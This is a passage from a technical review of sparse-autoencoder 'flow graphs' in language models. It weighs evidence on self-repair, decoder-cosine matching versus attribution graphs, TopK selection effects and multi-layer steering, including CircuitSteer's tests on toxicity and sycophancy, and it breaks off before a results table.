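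Results for single-word features suggest that the rest of the vector often still represents a concept after its feature is removed. Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens at the layer where they removed the feature, before later layers could affect the result. For 70.6% of the features in Gemma 2 2B, the word's average rank stayed within twice its original value or within the top five. The same was true of 96% to 98% of features from Llama Scope. The measure is lenient, though, since a fall from first to fifth place counts as recovery.

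A target feature may also survive because the same information is present at other tokens. Laptev and colleagues removed a predecessor only at the token where they observed the target, but attention can bring in the same concept from earlier tokens. In a passage about bosons, for example, many tokens carry information about particle physics. Removing the predecessor at all of them would show how much of the target's survival depends on attention.

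### Self-repair

Language models can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect on ordinary training text when they ablated single attention heads. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and part of it came from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written and erase less when that output is missing.

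More recent work suggests that "repair" is a misleading name for much of this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons by degrees, using a dose $\lambda$ that is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it signals the opposite answer. For a later component, the contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

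$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

A straight line with negative slope $\gamma$ means that the component always opposes the signal, in proportion to the signal's strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation. If the component were a backup that activated only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise once enough of the signal had been removed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contribution at two doses in between with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

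Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and selected components whose weights write words related to truth, so the proportion of opposing components they found is weak evidence about models in general. But the same mechanism can be applied to the worked example, where the predecessor has a cosine of 0.9 and adds 7.2 to the target's score. Suppose the layer's MLP always cancels a quarter of that, or 1.8. Removing the predecessor then subtracts 7.2 but also ends the cancellation, which restores 1.8. The score is now 4.6, so the target stays on even though no component has reacted to the loss.

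Self-repair can explain only some of the cases where a target feature stays active after a predecessor is removed. Laptev and colleagues measured the target at the end of the layer where they made the removal, so later layers could not compensate. That layer's attention and MLP blocks could still compensate for the loss of a residual predecessor. Nothing could compensate for the loss of an MLP predecessor, so if a target with only an MLP predecessor stays active, its score must come from something else in the residual stream. Self-repair could matter much more over longer paths.

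### Close matches that never fire

A predecessor can also have the right direction but no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit Mohamed Abdessalem Bal published in July 2026, showed this in a toy model whose true features are known. The model compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on these eight-dimensional vectors, matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the nearest decoder direction, and removed that SAE feature while the true one was present.

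In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90. Two of these matches, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired in 500 samples that contained the true feature, so removing them had no effect. In a deliberately poor SAE, 18 features had a match that reached 0.90. For three of them, removing the match had no effect, although the cosines ranged from 0.986 to 0.9995.

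The audit's 77% figure comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE, in which 17 of the 22 best matches never fired. The abstract describes all 17 as passing the 0.90 bar, but according to the detailed results only one did, with a cosine of 0.92. The later run is therefore a better guide to how often a close match is inert.

All five of the near-perfect inert matches had the same cause. The toy model stored pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE learned only one direction from each pair. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine when matching, so both members of a pair matched the same SAE feature, even though that feature can fire only for the member whose direction it learned. Flow graphs use the signed dot product, which is close to −1 for opposite directions, so this error wouldn't occur. The audit therefore gives less reason to distrust flow graphs than its near-perfect cosines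 suggest.

The inert match at 0.92 is more relevant because the sign was not the problem. Other features kept ranking above it in the TopK selection. The deactivation experiment would also miss such a predecessor. Because it is never active, its target either counts under another predecessor or goes into the "From nowhere" group, which Laptev and colleagues left out. A high success rate therefore can't show that inert matches are rare.

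The good SAE's cosines were also better predictors of how selectively a removal affected the right feature. Among matches that fired, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of this selectivity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. If this also holds in language models, edges from Gemma's attention SAEs, which Laptev and colleagues suspect were poorly trained, deserve less trust than their cosines suggest.

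Bal ran a small version of the audit on GPT-2 with 83 concepts defined by sets of prompts. Only seven had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those matches was inert. More worryingly, a single SAE feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The prompts may have given poor estimates of the concepts' directions, but nearest-direction matching in a flow graph can produce the same kind of hub. Two lineages that meet at a hub would appear to share a history when they may not.

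### Comparing two removals

A stricter test would remove a feature and its match in separate runs and compare the consequences. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, published in November 2026, Karl Li did this for SAEs trained on the same layer from different random seeds. If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output after removing the first feature and $\delta'$ is the change after removing its match, the error over a set of images is

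$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the two effects differ by at most half the size of the first. The pass rates of 12% to 70% given earlier use this threshold. Li also paired each feature with another feature's match, a kind of control that the flow-graph experiment lacks. None of these 4,608 mismatched pairs passed.

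In another check, Li separated direction from activity by copying an SAE, keeping its decoder directions in place, and moving the encoder vectors and biases to different features. Each feature then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its counterpart in the copy, but the two fired on different inputs. None of the 640 pairs passed. At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of 512 ordinary pairs also failed, even though their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7.

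The reason is visible at the layer where the removal takes place. Let $c$ be the cosine of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the two features' activations across tokens, and $g$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The error between the two vectors removed is then

$$1+g^2-2g\,c\,\rho$$

This value is small only if the features point the same way, fire on the same tokens and are about equally strong. For given $c$ and $\rho$, its minimum is $1-c^2\rho^2$, at $g=c\rho$, so $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87 for the value to reach 0.25. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.5, the cut-off for residual edges in steering graphs, can't reach 0.25 even if their activity agrees perfectly.

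The layer error predicted the full test well. In each setting, it was wrong for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. It also took about a hundredth of the computation per pair at layer 6, because it doesn't require running the later layers. One of the pairs it got wrong looked interchangeable at the layer, with an error of 0.178, but had an error of 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

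Li worked with vision models and compared SAEs at a single layer, so the pass rates don't carry over to flow graphs, though the method could. One would remove feature 9592 at layer 23, separately remove feature 14548 at layer 24, and compare the changes in the model's predictions, with shuffled matches as a control. The 0.25 limit may be too strict here, since layer 24 can also use the earlier feature for other things. But if the two are stages of one feature, removing them should have much more similar effects than removing mismatched pairs.

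## How lineage edges compare with measured effects between features

Changing a feature and rerunning the model is the surest way to learn what the feature affects, but each run tests only one change. An attribution graph uses derivatives to estimate the effects of many changes at once. A flow graph's edges come only from decoder directions. Comparing it with an attribution graph shows which effects a lineage can leave out.

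### The attribution matrix

Let $D$ be the decoder of an earlier SAE, with one direction $d_i$ per column, and let $E$ be the encoder of the SAE at the next layer, with one vector $w_j$ per row. The derivative $J$ of the transformer layer between them is a matrix. It turns a small change in the vector entering the layer into the resulting change in the vector leaving it. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the attribution graph as the product

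$$W=E\,J\,D,\qquad W_{ji}=w_j\cdot(J\,d_i)$$

Lowering the activation of feature $i$ by $a$ should lower the raw score of feature $j$ by about $a\,W_{ji}$. The estimate is exact if the layer responds linearly over the whole change.

A layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so $J=I+B$. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the vector passing through unchanged, and $B$ is the derivative of everything that attention and the MLP write. The attribution matrix therefore has two parts:

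$$W=E\,D+E\,B\,D$$

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) derives this split for the MLP block of a small language model. The first part comes from the weights and is the same for every text. The second depends on how strongly each neuron responds to its input, so it varies from token to token. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same kind of derivative across a single MLP and treats entries not close to zero as graph edges.

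A flow graph approximates the first part. If $B$ contributes nothing and every encoder vector points along its own feature's decoder direction, $W_{ji}$ is the cosine similarity of the two features times the length of $w_j$. Choosing the nearest direction then means choosing the largest entry in each row of $W$. Laptev and colleagues noted that matching matrices resemble the product of decoder and encoder weights, which earlier work had used to trace features through MLPs.

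For an edge from an MLP feature to a residual feature at the end of the same layer, $B$ is zero, so the cosine and the derivative can differ only because of a mismatch between encoder and decoder. Residual edges, which form the backbone of a lineage, have a whole layer of computation between their ends, so $B$ may not be zero for them.

### What the cosine leaves out

Suppose an earlier feature has the direction $(1,\,0)$, and the next SAE has features $x$ and $y$ with directions $(1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$. The encoder vectors of $x$ and $y$ equal their directions. The table shows how one extra unit of the earlier feature changes the two scores on three tokens.

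| What the layer writes in response | Change in $x$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 |
| $(0,\,0.8)$ | 1 | 0.8 |
| $(-0.9,\,-0.5)$ | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The cosine similarities are 1 and 0 in every row, so a flow graph always links the earlier feature to $x$ and never to $y$. In the second row, the layer uses one concept to produce a different one, and the flow graph has no edge for this effect. In the third, the layer erases most of the earlier feature, so that feature has almost no influence on $x$ even though their cosine similarity is 1. The layer also suppresses $y$, which nearest-direction matching can't represent because it selects the largest positive dot product.

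Li's matrix also omits any effect that attention carries from this token to later ones, because it holds every other token fixed.

### Strong effects without close matches

Droste and colleagues tested how often strong effects occur between features with low cosine similarity. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, they looked for pairs of features, one in the residual stream at layer 7 and one in the MLP output of layer 8, that together seemed to predict a third feature in the residual stream at layer 8. They then removed the MLP feature on tokens where both features in the pair were active, and counted the effect as strong if the third feature's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

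Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5%) passed. Most strong effects in this sample had no close match. In 88.0% of the triples that passed, neither source had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target, and in 62.1% neither reached 0.4. But a close match is a good sign of a strong effect, since 70.2% of triples passed when the MLP feature's cosine with the target was at least 0.7.

These figures don't directly show how many edges a flow graph would miss. Laptev and colleagues keep MLP features with cosines as low as 0.15 in their steering graphs, so many of the sources could still have qualified if they were the nearest match. The test for a strong effect is also lenient if the standard deviation is calculated over all tokens. The SAEs activate at most 100 of 33,024 features on each token, so the average feature is inactive on 99.7% of tokens and its standard deviation is small. If such a feature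 had strength 10 whenever it fired, two standard deviations would be about 1.1, and an 11% drop would count as strong.

The 88.0% is also hard to read as evidence of hidden computation because the MLP's contribution reaches the target by addition, so removing it can't reveal any processing in between. A source can strongly affect a target despite a low decoder cosine if the source is very active, if the target's encoder differs from its decoder, or if the target drops out of the TopK selection.

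A smaller experiment by Droste and colleagues is more informative on this point. They removed the residual feature and measured the effect on the MLP feature, which does involve the MLP's own computation. Among the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% showed a strong effect. They report no comparison with unrelated residual features, so general disruption may explain part of that share, and results from the highest-ranked pairs provide little evidence about typical ones. But the median effect was 40.6 standard deviations, which is hard to dismiss as barely passing the lenient test.

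Cosine similarity did better on Gemma 3 4B. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked triples out of 231,198, and 12,139 had strong effects. Neither cosine reached 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong triples, but both were below 0.4 in only 18.9%. Selecting 30,000 triples by the MLP feature's cosine alone recovered 68.2% of the strong ones. Selecting by the residual feature's cosine recovered 13.8%, though this is hardly a fair test, since the experiment always removed the MLP feature.

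### When the next SAE selects different features

Derivatives predict changes in raw scores, but a feature's activation also depends on whether the SAE keeps its score. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two largest scores, and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9. Removing an earlier feature lowers the second score to 2.8 and leaves the others unchanged. The SAE now keeps the third feature instead of the second, so the second feature's activation falls from 3 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9 even though its entry in $W$ is zero. The usual attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that the second feature's activation falls from 3 to 2.8.

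Li found that such changes occur in most cases in TopK SAEs. Li removed each active feature in turn at 512 text positions, using five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models. The selection of features at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

Li measured a prediction's error as the size of its mistake divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change has an error of 1. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the usual graph had a median error of 0.739. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, including inactive ones, and then applies the TopK rule again. Its median error was 0.121.

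The features that switched on were seldom those with the largest predicted increase. With the number of picks set correctly, picking the features with the largest predicted increases was correct only 2.6% of the time on this pair. Picking those closest to the cut-off was correct 43% of the time, and the margin graph, which combines the two criteria, was correct 85% of the time.

A lineage with only one successor per feature can at best identify the feature that weakens when its predecessor is removed, not the unrelated feature that becomes active instead. Someone who removes a feature and checks for effects only along its lineage could miss most of the change in the next SAE's activations.

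How far this applies to the published flow graphs is uncertain, because most of them use JumpReLU SAEs and Li measured no JumpReLU pairs. JumpReLU features also drop abruptly to zero, but one becoming active doesn't force another to zero, as it can in a TopK SAE. On one pair of plain ReLU SAEs, where activations fade smoothly to zero, features that entered or left the active set accounted for 5% of the squared change, and the usual graph's median error was 0.075. The usual graph is also more accurate for small interventions. Reducing a feature by 10% changed the TopK selection in 19% to 25% of cases, and on the Pythia-70M pair the graph's error was 0.017.

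### Better activations, worse predictions of the output

More accurate predictions of SAE activations did not lead to more accurate predictions of what the model does. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer "the keys are" to "the keys is". Li predicted how each intervention at layer 3 would change the activations at layer 4, wrote the predicted activations into the model, and measured its preference for the correct verb. Over 4,893 interventions, the margin graph had a mean error of 0.285, which was worse than both the usual graph (0.146) and predicting no change (0.237).

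The reason is the part of the vector that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction changes by about the difference between two full-strength directions, even when the stream changes only slightly. On the five public TopK pairs, the median change due to entering and leaving features was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the stream. In the real model, an opposite change in the unreconstructed part cancels the excess. Li's test kept that part fixed, so the excess remained.

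Much of the switching is therefore a change in how the SAE represents the vector, with little change in the vector itself. This makes the omissions in flow graphs partly excusable, since some of the omitted effects may make little difference to the model. It also means that a measured effect between two features doesn't necessarily reflect the model's computation. However, the output test covers only one task and one small pair of SAEs, and results could differ for others.

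The unreconstructed part causes even larger errors over longer paths. When Li predicted effects two layers ahead, a single derivative through both layers, with no SAE in the middle, had an error of 0.053. Going through the features of the middle SAE raised the error to 0.884, or to 0.999 with the margin graph, which is about as bad as predicting no change.

A lineage goes through one feature at every layer, so it discards even more of the vector than Li's chain did. To show that a feature at layer 6 influences one at layer 24, researchers should therefore measure the effect from end to end. This need not be slow. Li found that rerunning the layer for 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor, while building and using the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

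### How many features one feature can affect

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed features one at a time and counted the effects. The model was again Geneformer, whose SAEs share few directions between layers. The counts show how much a single-successor lineage could omit, but they are not estimates for Gemma or GPT-2, because Geneformer is not a language model.

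Kendiukhov removed each of 4,065 features at layer 5 while the model processed 20 cells, and compared the activations of all features at layers 6, 11 and 17. An effect counted if it was larger than half a standard deviation and met a consistency threshold. This gave 1,393,850 effects, with a mean of 343 and a median of 284 per feature. Eight features had no effects that counted, and one had 2,138.

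The average of 343 covers three layers. About half of the effects were at layer 6, where removing a feature changed an average of 171 out of 4,608 features. A lineage with only one successor at layer 6 would leave out at least 170 of the changed features on average.

Some of these effects may be due to chance. Of about 56 million possible pairs, 2.5% met the criteria. If each cell counts as one observation, samples of 20 cells would differ by half a standard deviation in a few percent of comparisons even with no real effect. But chance alone wouldn't explain why the number of effects per feature fell from 171 at layer 6 to 63 at layer 17.

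*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a companion study, provides another check using 200 cells and 30 features at layer 5. The number of effects per feature fell from 191 at the next layer to 62 at layer 17, close to the counts with 20 cells. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because the 30 features were chosen for their clear biological meaning and the study's totals are inconsistent. It reports 52,116 effects overall, but its counts for the four source layers add up to 164,872.

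The companion study also found that removing a feature lowered the later feature's activation in 80.1% of cases and raised it in the rest, so roughly a fifth of the effects were suppression, which flow graphs can't show. Kendiukhov calls the 80.1% "inhibitory", but a feature whose removal weakens another was presumably supporting it. Where biological databases described both features, only 52.9% of effects joined features with a term in common. Sharing one term is a weak test of similarity, since some related pairs shared more than a hundred.

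Kendiukhov also compared these effects with a list of features that tend to fire together with earlier ones. Between 91% and 95% of the features affected by a removal were on the list, which Kendiukhov took as support for both methods. But the list contained 89% to 95% of all the features in the layer, so a random selection of features would have overlapped with it almost as much.

Many of the effects overlap. When Kendiukhov removed three features from the same biological pathway at once, the combined effect was about 59% of the sum of the separate effects. Counting edges therefore overstates how much of the later activity depends on any one feature, and no single predecessor explains a target with several interchangeable sources.

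### Continuity and influence

Flow graphs describe continuity between features, while attribution graphs describe influence. Two features are continuous if they represent the same concept at different depths. One feature influences another if changing the first changes the second. A feature for plural nouns may influence a later feature for the verb "are" without representing the same concept. Two MLPs may also each write a direction for particle physics in response to the same word, in which case the directions share a meaning but neither influences the other.

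Lineage edges and measured effects often coincide in the residual stream, where removing a feature's nearest predecessor in Gemma often switched the feature off. But the strongest influence on a feature often comes from one with a different meaning. In adjacent GPT-2 layers, a language model judged 8.6% of feature pairs chosen by estimated influence to be similar, compared with 66.2% of pairs chosen by cosine similarity. On Gemma's MLP outputs, however, Cao and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction.

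Joint activity also can't establish whether one feature influences another. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that statistics computed from a model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Two models could respond identically to every vector the prompts produce, and so show the same correlations on those prompts, but respond differently when an intervention moves the vector in a new direction.

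In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed the probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, derivatives correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the model's score for the answer in 91% to 97% of cases where removal had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions based on correlations. These are derivatives of the model's output, so they avoid the problem of a later SAE changing which features it selects.

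The evidence supports the claim that a strong edge in a flow graph usually marks a direction that continues from one point to the next and is worth testing for influence. Laptev and colleagues claim more, describing a flow graph as a "circuit-like computational pathway" and their approach as a causal framework. A missing edge is poor evidence that two features don't interact. Attribution graphs also have a limit, because a large derivative doesn't show that two features represent the same concept.

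The two methods could be combined by calculating both parts of $W$ for each edge of a lineage. Let $d$ be the earlier feature's decoder direction and $w$ the later feature's encoder vector. For features 9592 and 14548, the particle-physics pair at layers 23 and 24, the test would compare $w\cdot d$ with $w\cdot(J\,d)$ on a range of physics texts. If the values are close, layer 24 mostly passes the feature on. If $w\cdot(J\,d)$ is much smaller, the layer partly erases the feature, and if it is much larger, the layer uses the earlier feature to write more of the same concept.

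## Steering a model through linked features at several layers

A lineage contains a feature at each of many layers, so someone who wants to suppress or promote a concept can intervene at all of those layers instead of one. Laptev and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B and found that it usually changed the text more than steering at a single layer. It is less clear whether the links between features produced the improvement or whether intervening in more places would have been enough.

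### One large push or several small ones

Attention and MLP blocks read a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so a large addition weakens everything else they read. If the stream's vector has length 100, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length leaves the original content at 71% of its former strength after rescaling, while adding one of length 25 leaves it at 97%. Laptev and colleagues similarly argue that several small adjustments avoid the dramatic changes that one large adjustment makes to the model's internal vectors. Repeated interventions can also counter self-repair, since they remove a concept again if a later layer writes it back.

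Steering vectors added to the residual stream stay there, so four additions of strength 25 in the same direction total 100 after the last one. Only the layers between the first and last additions receive less. Removing a concept works differently. In the example below, a concept has strength 10 after layer 12, and each later layer adds 2.

| Intervention | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
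|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| remove the concept once | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| remove it at every layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| add 5 once | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| add 5 at every layer | 15 | 22 | 29 | 36 |

Removing linked features at several layers stops having an effect once their activations reach zero, provided the researcher measures those activations in the altered run. Adding features has no such limit, so promoting a concept at many layers should be riskier than suppressing it.

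Steering vectors can also interfere with each other. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), simply chaining vectors for several personality traits quickly made the text incoherent. Training each vector on activations already shifted by the earlier vectors gave stronger effects at the same perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a model to predict. As another safeguard, *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) skips any layer whose steering vector poorly distinguishes examples of the behaviour from other text.

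Strong steering may damage fluency because it gives the stream's vector values that ordinary text never produces. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a model with a sparse bottleneck in front of every MLP, which ordinary transformers lack. The bottleneck can discard the unusual components before they spread. Steering reached a peak concept score of about 0.23 in this model, versus 0.18 in an ordinary one, and fluency fell more slowly as steering grew stronger. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, steer by replacing the whole vector at every layer with an altered reconstruction, which also adds a new error each time and passes it to later layers.

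### Suppressing a science theme

Laptev and colleagues first tried to stop Gemma from writing about scientific concepts. They chose ten starting features from Neuronpedia, including ones for gravity, dark matter, quantum theory and particle physics (feature 14548). They built a flow graph from each, read the descriptions of the features along it, and selected by hand those that still seemed relevant.

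The model then continued the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is" for up to 96 tokens. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the result from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of the theme. With both ratings scaled to run from 0 to 1, the total score was

$$(1-\text{theme})\times\text{coherence}$$

A text with a theme rating of 0.2 and a coherence of 0.8 would score 0.64. Nonsense that avoids the theme would score close to 0.

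Laptev and colleagues compared two ways of using the graph. The per-layer method rescales only the selected features at one layer, while the cumulative method rescales those at that layer and all earlier ones. Both scored better than rescaling the starting features alone and were less sensitive to the strength of the intervention, and the cumulative method scored best. With stronger rescaling, scores improved and the best single layer moved towards the start of the model. The researchers suggest that when features are removed at an early layer, later layers can still restore general linguistic information.

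The cumulative method's advantage fits the argument for repeated removal, but it doesn't show that the flow graphs yielded better features than another method would have. The ten starting features already lie in seven different layers, and the graphs added many more features. A fair comparison would need an equally large set chosen without the graphs, for example by searching the feature descriptions at every layer for physics. The experiment also used only one theme and one prompt.

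### Promoting four themes

Laptev and colleagues tried to promote four themes: anger and frustration, mental health, weddings, and religion. For each theme, they started with one feature at layer 12 and built its flow graph with the usual 0.5 cut-off. They then added the selected decoder directions at every token while the model continued the prompt "I think".

They spread a single strength $s$ over the layers according to three schedules. The constant schedule uses $s$ throughout. The linear one starts at $s$ on the graph's first layer and falls to 1 on its last. The exponential one uses

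$$s'=s\,e^{-0.05\,l}$$

at layer $l$. The table applies them to an imaginary graph with one feature per layer from layer 6 to layer 18 and $s=8$. It ignores folding, which the researchers also used to adjust for each feature's typical activation.

| Schedule | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Total over 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8 | 8 | 8 | 104 |
| Linear | 8 | 4.5 | 1 | 58.5 |
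| Exponential | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 58 |

If the directions were identical, the linear and exponential schedules would each add about seven times as much as a single push of 8, and the constant schedule 13 times as much. Comparing them at equal $s$ would therefore mostly measure the effect of pushing harder. Laptev and colleagues tried several values of $s$ and reported the best result for each layer, which is a fairer comparison.

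The cumulative methods usually made the theme more prominent but could make the text less coherent. This matches the expected difference between adding and removing. Layer 12 was not always the best layer, even though it contained all four starting features.

The scoring was lenient towards flow graphs because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to give credit for any explainable connection to the theme. For example, the Italian language or Roman architecture counted as evidence of the history of Rome. A lineage that drifts into neighbouring subjects can therefore score well.

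The comparison also used a weak form of single-layer steering. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) tested three kinds of vector at layer 12 of the same model on nine topics, scoring each by multiplying its ratings for topic and coherence. The average score was 0.13 for a feature's decoder direction, 0.22 for the difference between average activations on positive and negative examples, and 0.36 for a vector designed to produce the desired effects. Laptev and colleagues compared their multi-layer method only with decoder directions, so their method may not beat a better vector at one layer.

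A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that the graphs help. To steer the model toward the topic of research methodology, the team again started from ten features, all at layer 12 or later. The best results came from layer 5 features that the team had found using the flow graphs. Laptev and colleagues caution that they hadn't tuned the settings properly, and a search of the layer 5 descriptions might have found the same features. Still, the graphs led the team to useful places to intervene that the original search had missed.

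### The London graph

Laptev and colleagues also propose that flow graphs can explain the side effects of steering. Their main example is layer 12 feature 14455, for mentions of London. They cite Chalnev and colleagues, who observed that steering strongly with this feature leads to text about fashion, design and exhibitions. The feature's flow graph has fashion-related features in its first half and features for conferences at layers 17 and 18. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the London feature contains the meanings of its predecessors.

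However, the fashion text came from a vector that Chalnev and colleagues designed, not from the feature's decoder direction. They measured how 50,000 steering vectors changed the SAE features active in the generated text, fitted a linear model to the results, and derived a vector that should raise the London feature. This vector scored 0.538 at its best strength, 100, and its output collapsed into fashion shows and art exhibitions only at strengths of around 160 and above. They report that steering with the decoder direction produced no mentions of London even at high strength, and its best score was 0.006. The flow graph follows the decoder direction, so it does not describe the vector that had the side effect.

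The two vectors may be similar enough for the explanation to hold. But steering at layer 12 can't directly activate fashion features at earlier layers, which have already run. The layer 12 direction would itself have to contain something about fashion, which could be tested by comparing it with fashion features in the layer 12 dictionary. Another possible explanation is that the model associates London with galleries and fashion because much writing about London is about them.

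The researchers also knew the side effect before they looked at the graph, and with about 26 layers of short descriptions to choose from, a reader can often find one that fits. The wedding graph has the same weakness. Its early features concern official meetings and agreements, which Laptev and colleagues connect with the formal side of marriage and with the ceremony-related words that steering produced.

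Some side effects of steering depend on what a feature leads to, and tracing the feature back through earlier layers may help little with those. Chalnev and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it makes the model write the digits of years, because a year often comes next. They also collected wedding-related features in an earlier Gemma model, once by similarity of effect and once by similarity of decoder direction. Five features appeared in both searches, two only in the search by direction, and 11 only in the search by effect. The counts are rough because the team picked the features by hand, but the search by direction missed most of the features with related effects.

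### Predicting side effects in advance

A better test is to predict side effects before steering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) did this for 300 features in each of four models, though without flow graphs. Duan added each feature's direction at the last token and measured stability (how consistently the output changed across contexts) and collateral spread (how many later features changed). A simple linear model predicted both from statistics available before steering, such as how crowded the feature's surroundings are and which words its direction makes more likely. The table shows the rank correlations between predicted and measured values, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

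| Model | Stability | Number of later features changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Predictions were weakest for Gemma, the model used for the flow-graph steering tests, and there they partly reflected the size of the effect and how strongly the feature normally fires. When Duan used them to choose cleaner features for Gemma, the spread per unit of effect fell only from 0.450 to 0.433, and stability did not improve. For GPT-2, spread fell from 4.01 to 3.49 and stability rose from 0.54 to 0.61.

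The most useful statistic also differed between models, so the study found no universal warning sign. Crowding was best for GPT-2, the strength of a feature's direct effect on word scores was best for spread in Llama, and the length of the encoder vector was best for Gemma. The study still gives flow graphs a clear standard to meet, which is that adding information about a feature's lineage should improve predictions for features whose side effects nobody has yet seen.

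### CircuitSteer

In August 2026, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, combined geometry with activity. Their method draws an edge between features $i$ and $j$ at successive SAE layers on a prompt if both activations exceed 1.5 and the cosine similarity of their decoder directions exceeds 0.10. It then compares how often each edge appears on prompts that show the target behaviour ($D_+$) and on contrasting prompts ($D_-$):

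$$S(i\to j)=P(i\to j\mid D_+)-P(i\to j\mid D_-)$$

An edge that appears on 40% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones has a score of 0.30. The method drops edges that score 0.05 or less and keeps the top 30.

At each layer $l$, it averages the decoder directions of the set $F_l$ of features that belong to at least one remaining edge, and adds a multiple of the average to the stream:

$$v_l=\frac{1}{|F_l|}\sum_{i\in F_l}d_i,\qquad h_l\leftarrow h_l+\lambda v_l$$

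A negative $\lambda$ suppresses the behaviour.

CircuitSteer's edges are much looser than those in a flow graph. In Gemma, the SAEs are at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, so each edge skips five layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps are five to eight layers. On GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found that direct matches over six layers kept their meaning only about a fifth of the time. The cosine threshold of 0.10 is barely above the 0.08 expected for the best match in a random dictionary, and it corresponds to 1% of a direction's squared length. By comparison, a direction that turned steadily, with a cosine of 0.9 at each of six steps, could have a cosine of 0.53 between the first and last layers. An edge is therefore weak evidence that one concept has persisted, although the activity and contrast requirements make it more selective than the cosine alone.

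Averaging only partly keeps the strength of the push independent of the number of features, although Saadatinia and colleagues describe it as a way to do so. The average of eight unit vectors has length 0.35 if they are perpendicular and 0.75 if the typical cosine between them is 0.5. The same $\lambda$ can therefore produce pushes of quite different sizes, which makes it harder to compare versions of the method that select different features.

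### Results on toxicity, anger and sycophancy

The main tests covered toxic continuations of web text (RealToxicityPrompts), toxic comments (Jigsaw), anger, and sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's stated opinion on a multiple-choice question. The researchers measured the drop in the average probability of the behaviour. They accepted a result only if the drop was at least 0.02 and the ratio of perplexity with steering to perplexity without it was between 0.01 and 1.5. The table compares CircuitSteer with the best of eight alternatives on each task.

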